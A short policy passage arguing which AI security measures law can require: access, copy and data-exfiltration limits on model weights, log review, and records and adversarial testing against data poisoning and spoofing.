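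The case for legally requiring security measures is strongest for large developers and for measures an outsider can verify: limits on who can access the model's weights, how many copies exist and how much data can leave, and checks that someone reads the logs. These measures mostly address theft and intrusion. For data poisoning and spoofing, a law can sensibly require records, adversarial testing and limits on what a deceived model can do.
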